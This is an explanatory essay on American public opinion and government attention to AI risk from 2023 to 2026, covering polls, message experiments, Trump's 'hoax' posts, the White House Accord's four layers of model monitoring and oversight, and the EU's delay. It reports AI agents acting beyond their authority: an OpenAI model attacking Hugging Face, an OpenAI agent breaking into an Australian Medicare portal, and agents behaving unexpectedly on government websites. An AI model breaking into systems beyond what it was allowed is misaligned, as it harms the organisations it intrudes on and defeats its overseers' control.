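People also fear a somewhat different danger from the one Amodei emphasised. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face.

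Even so, most people want some restraint. When Politico's poll asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac's poll offered four options, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Some people who want a slowdown probably choose a pause when they have only two options.

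In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 60% of adults both distrust the companies' leaders and support such standards. People can therefore distrust these leaders and still want action, and their distrust may be one reason they want outsiders to set the rules.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harm

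Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the accusation that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (Neuroscience News, *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*).

Each participant read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, headlines about present problems such as discrimination and disinformation, or headlines about AI's benefits. The researchers then compared how worried each group was about catastrophes and about present harms. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a convenient result.

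The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. In all the experiments, people were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. This is good evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about individual psychology, because worrying about a new danger doesn't appear to make people worry less about others.

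These experiments don't fully answer Sarah Shoker's complaint. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so journalists and lawmakers might neglect present harms even if their readers and voters stayed just as concerned about them. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than hearing public warnings for years. And the experiments varied the kind of danger but not the speaker, so they can't show whether a warning from a chief executive works as well as one from a professor.

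### Which messages make people want to act

A warning can raise concern without moving anyone to act. Trippenbach and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with 1,063 Americans and 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

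Their method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose. It worked as follows:

1. A participant saw four of the 18 messages, picked at random.
2. The participant chose the most compelling and the least compelling of the four.
3. The participant repeated this 15 times, and so saw each message about three times on average.
4. The researchers scored each message by how often people had picked it as best and as worst, so that a message picked equally often as both scored about zero.

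The method avoids the common problem of people rating nearly everything highly. Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk had the lowest average score of the six themes and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and they find it hard to care about things unconnected to their own lives. These ideas come from earlier psychological research, and the message test did not check which was responsible. Other explanations are possible, including that people didn't believe the extinction messages.

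The survey also ranked the six themes against each other, so one had to come last even if all six would have persuaded people. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than contacting a politician. That difference matters because participants in the paper's focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own risk of losing one to political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

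Several of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to take AI risk more seriously. They accept that AI might cause human extinction, so they had no obvious motive to find that this message works badly. They also note that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This is consistent with people responding more to a specific harm than to a general warning, though they may have searched out of curiosity rather than concern.

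### The leaders' word against a real incident

Two rounds of focus groups, one in late July 2026 and one in August, came closest to testing company leaders as messengers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes these rounds, which had separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about it from moment to moment.

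The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August, the full story of the attack on Hugging Face had come out, so the researchers replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of what OpenAI's model had done. According to Engagious, the change had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants who might earlier have dismissed the danger as fearmongering now had a real example. Most had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

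This supports the argument that listeners should look at tests and incidents instead of guessing what a chief executive believes. Someone who distrusts Altman can still be alarmed that an AI system broke into another company. It may also help explain why liberals and conservatives have moved apart, if liberals were more willing to believe the leaders.

Focus groups are small, though, and this was not a controlled comparison. The researchers changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, they replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and they acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood science fiction. Any of these changes might have helped. The groups also heard about present problems before future ones, so the attack might have been less persuasive by itself.

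The researchers also tested an optimistic script that promised rapid progress in health, food production and the economy, and participants did not believe many of its promises. This disbelief did not make people reject every warning, since liberals in July still found the leaders' warnings fairly convincing. Participants in the first round supported the six safety policies the researchers described whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, so a campaigner would not need to settle the argument about extinction to win support for those policies.

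### Why polls cannot isolate the effect of overclaiming

Two plausible accounts link the public's poor opinion of AI to the companies' own statements, though neither tests whether the statements caused the distrust. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argued in March that chief executives' bleak predictions help them raise money but frighten consumers, and cited an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. The campaign group Public Citizen made a related argument in *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, which contrasts the companies' years of warnings with their later efforts to win people over through lobbying.

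In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Disappointment with products that fell short of their advertising seems an unlikely cause, because it should also have lowered trust in AI's output. In March 2026, 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, largely unchanged from a year earlier, and the share using AI for research had risen from 37% to 51%. The share who thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI had also hardly changed. This is only a rough check, and disappointment may still help explain why trust was low to begin with.

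Job fears fit the timing much better. In the same period, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of workers at least somewhat concerned that AI would make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Pew found a slower rise in the share expecting fewer jobs, from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, which is half the increase over about twice the time.

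AI companies may have contributed to public fears about job loss. Altman and other chief executives have predicted great disruption, and a claim that AI will soon do most office work can impress investors while frightening office workers. If such a claim turns out to be exaggerated, it will have increased concern through overclaiming rather than led people to dismiss the danger. The polls can't separate the effect of these predictions from the effect of seeing colleagues lose work.

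Some people dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with what anyone has said about it. Quinnipiac found in March that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 72% of those opponents cited electricity costs. Income matters too. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), 60% of people with household incomes above $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 38% of all adults. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that many people see AI as part of an economic system that already works against them. If so, AI company leaders would be unpopular even if they had never exaggerated.

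An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could show a random half of the participants old company claims that proved exaggerated, then give everyone the same warning, attributed to either a chief executive or a university scientist. They would again need to ask about trust, likelihood and priority separately. If the old claims reduced only trust in the chief executive, overclaiming would have damaged the companies' reputations without making the public complacent. If the claims also made people dismiss the scientist, overclaiming would do much more harm, because it would discredit people who hadn't exaggerated.

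## What happened to government attention

Official attention to AI safety rose in 2023, fell in 2025 and partly returned in 2026, and company statements are only one possible reason. In 2023, a US president ordered AI companies to report their safety tests. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll completed on October 5, 2026, 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough or was not taking them seriously at all, and 54% said the same of Congress, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026).

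### How to measure attention

Researchers usually measure government attention by counting what officials do, such as giving speeches, introducing bills, holding hearings, signing executive orders and hiring staff. Some of these actions require much more commitment than others. A speech takes little effort, and a legislator can introduce a bill knowing it will never pass. A hearing uses a committee's time. An executive order can redirect federal agencies at once, but the next president can revoke it. Staff and budgets are the best sign of lasting attention, because a government has to keep paying for them.

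Members of Congress proposed 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to figures cited in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, a 440% increase, and enacted 14 of them. Later figures are less complete. Stanford University's AI Index found that legislators in 75 countries mentioned AI about 21% more often in 2024 than in 2023. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both houses of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, a figure too vague to compare with the earlier counts. Some of those bills were meant to help the industry grow, so a high count can reflect enthusiasm for AI as well as fear of it.

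In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", using pollution as his main example. At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who expect a quick solution. Next, people learn how much the solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices. They grow discouraged or bored, and a newer problem replaces the old one. After that the problem attracts only occasional bursts of interest, though agencies founded during the alarm often survive. Downs thought the cycle was most likely when few people suffered directly from a problem and when its causes also brought large benefits to many people or to a powerful few, as AI does.

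### The rise in 2023

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, let politicians try a language model themselves. Within seven months, Sam Altman had testified to the Senate and the heads of the leading companies had signed the statement on extinction. Some officials repeated these warnings as reasons to act. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it in October, a few days before he hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

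Other officials interpreted the warnings as being about concerns they already had. At the Senate hearing, Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 remark about the threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, according to a government fact sheet copied on Longterm Wiki. On October 30, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. That week at Bletchley, 28 countries signed a declaration focused heavily on safety, according to MeriTalk. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test advanced models.

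The best before-and-after evidence on officials comes from Hatz and colleagues, who surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023.

| View of local US officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
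| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The second survey took place around the time of Altman's testimony and the extinction statement, so it cannot separate the effect of company warnings from that of ChatGPT. Hatz and colleagues accept that other events may have contributed too. But these officials mostly expected familiar dangers. Across the two surveys, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% more misinformation over the coming decades.

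State legislatures had similar priorities. The AI laws they passed in 2023 covered issues such as police use of AI, automated profiling and faked political advertisements. The companies' talk of extinction seems to have influenced summits and national leaders more than it influenced the people writing most of the laws.

### The fall in 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His party had promised this during the campaign, so the change of president is the simplest explanation for the revocation. A week later, US technology shares fell sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. This strengthened the argument that safety rules would help China win the AI race.

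At the next major summit, held in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Both countries also dropped the word "safety" from the names of their testing institutes that year.

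Vance gave the companies' motives as one reason. When a large established firm asks for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether those rules would benefit the public or the firm. But he did not doubt the industry's claims about what AI would achieve, and his case against regulation depended on them. Overclaiming can therefore make safety seem less urgent even when people believe the claims, because they think caution would mean giving up larger benefits.

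By May 2025 OpenAI was also asking for less regulation than it had asked for in 2023. Federal policy moved the same way. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* notes that the administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, favoured fewer regulations.

The states were much harder to stop. The House voted to bar them from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that ban by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House then drew up a legislative proposal to override such laws without creating a new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed the proposal as not enacted in a copy from July 2026.

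Downs's cycle does not fit 2025 very well. He expected the public to lose interest, but in Pew's polls the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI stayed at about half. The federal executive changed its priorities, while the public and the states did not. The cycle fits better in its prediction that institutions created while attention is high will outlast it. The British testing institute survived its change of name and was ready to examine Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

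International meetings moved in the same direction as Washington. At a February 2026 summit in India, the US delegation called for the "rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the summit's declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". The United Nations still wanted a global system, and in July it opened a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes.

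### The return in 2026

On June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. This was the first sign of renewed federal attention. The order cannot have been a response to OpenAI's models attacking Hugging Face, which happened in July. A more likely cause is Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was dangerous, which British tests had partly confirmed by the time Trump signed the order.

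The government kept the framework secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 9, 2026), a group of policy advocates urged Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to frontier systems. Secrecy might protect security information, but it also keeps voters from judging how strict the reviews are.

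Attention then grew quickly in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for slower progress. On Monday, September 14, Trump answered with six social media posts. He wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world another hoax, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He compared it to warnings about climate change and to the investigation of his links with Russia. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

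Congress was unlikely to overrule Trump. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a consensus as elusive while he opposed regulation. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group on the Senate Commerce Committee was negotiating a bill, which OpenAI supported more than other companies did. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Two weeks later, Johnson appeared with AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

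### Why Trump did not believe the warnings

Trump seems to distrust many warnings from experts and opponents, whatever AI companies have got wrong in the past, so his reaction may not be an example of the false-alarm effect. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) reports that on September 21 he complained about "the same people" who had said "We'll all be dead", and insisted that robots would not be attacking humans any time soon. That complaint resembles the effect, but he had already put AI fears in the same category as climate change and his own impeachments.

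Trump rejected the claim that AI is dangerous, but he did not think the companies were exaggerating its power. On September 29 he vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he said would eclipse the Industrial Revolution. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) lists other reasons for his enthusiasm, including the race with China, the booming stock market and data centres as visible signs of growth.

Trump and his adviser David Sacks also gave nearly opposite accounts of why companies were asking for rules. Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking regulation to gain an advantage. Trump asked why AI firms wanted regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If Trump was right that regulation would ruin the companies, their request for it gave him more reason to take their warning seriously. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also called the alarm a coordinated "psyop" linked to the elections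 and to competition from freely available models.

In these statements, Vance, Trump and Sacks objected to the companies' motives or to the downsides of acting. None of them argued that companies had oversold their chatbots and so could not be trusted when they warned of catastrophe. Other officials may have drawn that conclusion privately, but the statements of these few are weak support for the idea that overclaiming made the US government ignore safety warnings.

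Officials elsewhere treated the companies' models as a reason for concern. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote on September 13 that AI endangered his country's national security, and singled out Mythos and an OpenAI model for their hacking abilities. Chen was no more neutral than Trump, since he was partly interested in warning China about American technology. On September 14, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on governments and companies to act urgently.

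### The White House Accord

Fifteen days after his "hoax" posts, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. The Accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

1. The company monitors each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure the model does not hack other systems.
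2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but its measures are voluntary and create no new legal requirements. It mentions that governments might eventually turn them into law. It also sets no consequences for a company that breaks its commitments, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

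The Accord gave Amodei part of what he had asked for in September. It includes outside evaluation, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But it does not limit the pace of development, and none of its four layers gives anyone outside a company the power to stop a release. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

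On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human, and many of the strongest warnings are about AI of that kind. If officials also use the word for a program that sorts tax forms, they may find it harder to discuss those warnings clearly. This case of strategic polysemy is unusual because a government chose the inflated word.

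The White House added deadlines on December 3. The six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start work before the standards they should check for are settled. But the deadlines make the promises easier to test, since outsiders can see in January whether each company has named an auditor.

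| Date | Measure | Did it bind AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| July and September 2023 | Safety commitments by 15 companies | No |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Yes, for reporting on the largest models |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | No |
| August 2024 | EU's AI Act enters into force | Yes, in stages |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Ended the reporting duty |
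| June 2026 | Trump's order on reviewing frontier models | No |
| July 2026 | EU amends the AI Act | Postponed binding duties |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | No |

By this measure, federal attention in 2026 has not returned to its 2023 level. The Accord is more detailed than the Bletchley Declaration, but it lacks the legal force of Biden's order. States are doing more, and existing agencies can still use their ordinary powers, as the FTC did when it demanded safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

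### Europe's delay

The European Union had gone further than Washington, but it slowed down just as alarm was growing. Its rules for high-risk uses of AI were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

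The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, so it was not a response to the events of that summer. At the time of the proposal, the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. European businesses, worried about costs and falling behind the United States and China, had also campaigned for more time. The delay applied to rules on risky uses of AI, not to the separate duties for makers of the most powerful models, so it is weak evidence of how seriously the EU took the September warnings. It does show how long it takes to turn alarm about AI into binding rules.

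### Incidents and other causes

The Accord's text suggests that AI incidents were an important cause. Its line about models hacking other systems follows incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed, as Mascellino notes. Only four days before the signing, OpenAI revealed its agents' unexpected behaviour on US government websites.

Australia is a clearer case, because Trump's politics played a smaller part there. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australian ministers had also heard the AI companies'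 general warnings, so the breach may not have been the only cause. But unlike those warnings, the breach gave them a victim and a late disclosure to respond to.

The effects of the incidents and of company statements cannot be completely separated. Governments learned of most of these incidents from company disclosures, and Amodei used the Hugging Face attack to support his warning. Trump wrote about AI takeover weeks after the attack became public, but within two days of Amodei's essay. It seems likely that the incidents made the danger credible and that the chief executives then kept politicians from easily avoiding the subject.

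Three other causes help to explain what governments did with that attention.

Competition with China was a reason for caution about regulation throughout these years, so it explains the weakness of the US response better than its timing. Trump cited this competition again in September, shortly before China's president, Xi Jinping, was due at the White House. But it does not rule out cooperation. In 2026 all G20 members, including China, endorsed a US-backed framework for regulating AI, though it was non-binding and discouraged countries from setting up new regulators.

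The midterm elections gave politicians a reason to look responsive. Trump signed the Accord five weeks before the vote, when data centres had become a major campaign issue. But the White House set the Accord's deadlines for a month after the election, so it was probably more than a campaign gesture.

Economic dependence may matter most in the long run. The September warnings came as share prices were falling, and Trump had treated the AI boom as proof of his own success. A government that relies on AI investment for growth has a strong reason to prefer promises to binding limits. This resembles the stage of Downs's cycle in which people learn what a solution would cost, except that the government seems to have noticed well before the public did.

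### What voters were asking for

Voters wanted more regulation well before the chief executives' September appeals, so those appeals cannot have created the demand, though earlier warnings may have contributed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that in February and March 2026, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a May Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address the issue.

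The October Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation. The local officials gave fairly similar answers in 2023, when 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought government should regulate AI. The questions differ, since a person can want regulation without wanting it to be stricter. Even so, Republican voters and local officials both appear much more supportive of regulation than the Republican administration is.

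Voters and the White House also differ about which risks matter. In the same poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for competition from foreign workers and 60% for illegal immigration. According to the Taiwanese account, 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, and 56% wanted to limit the building of data centres. The Accord partly addresses the worry about losing control of AI, but it doesn't address job losses or data centres.

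*Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters taken on September 15 and 16, found that 76% put safety first and 12% put innovation first, with almost no difference between the parties. Only 13% thought Trump put safety first. The question presented a stark choice, and people might answer differently if they were told what they would have to give up for safety.

The Accord does not seem to have satisfied them. In a November Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. Yet general opinion of AI had improved slightly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable in the first days of October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. This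 could be the start of the fading interest that Downs described, or people may like using AI and still want it regulated. The second reading fits the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, which was taken in almost the same week as Navigator's and found strong support for stricter rules.

Politicians can ignore a popular demand if few people base their vote on it. In early summer, AI was a top issue for very few voters. That probably allowed the White House to respond to widespread demand for regulation with a voluntary agreement, and allowed Congress to wait.
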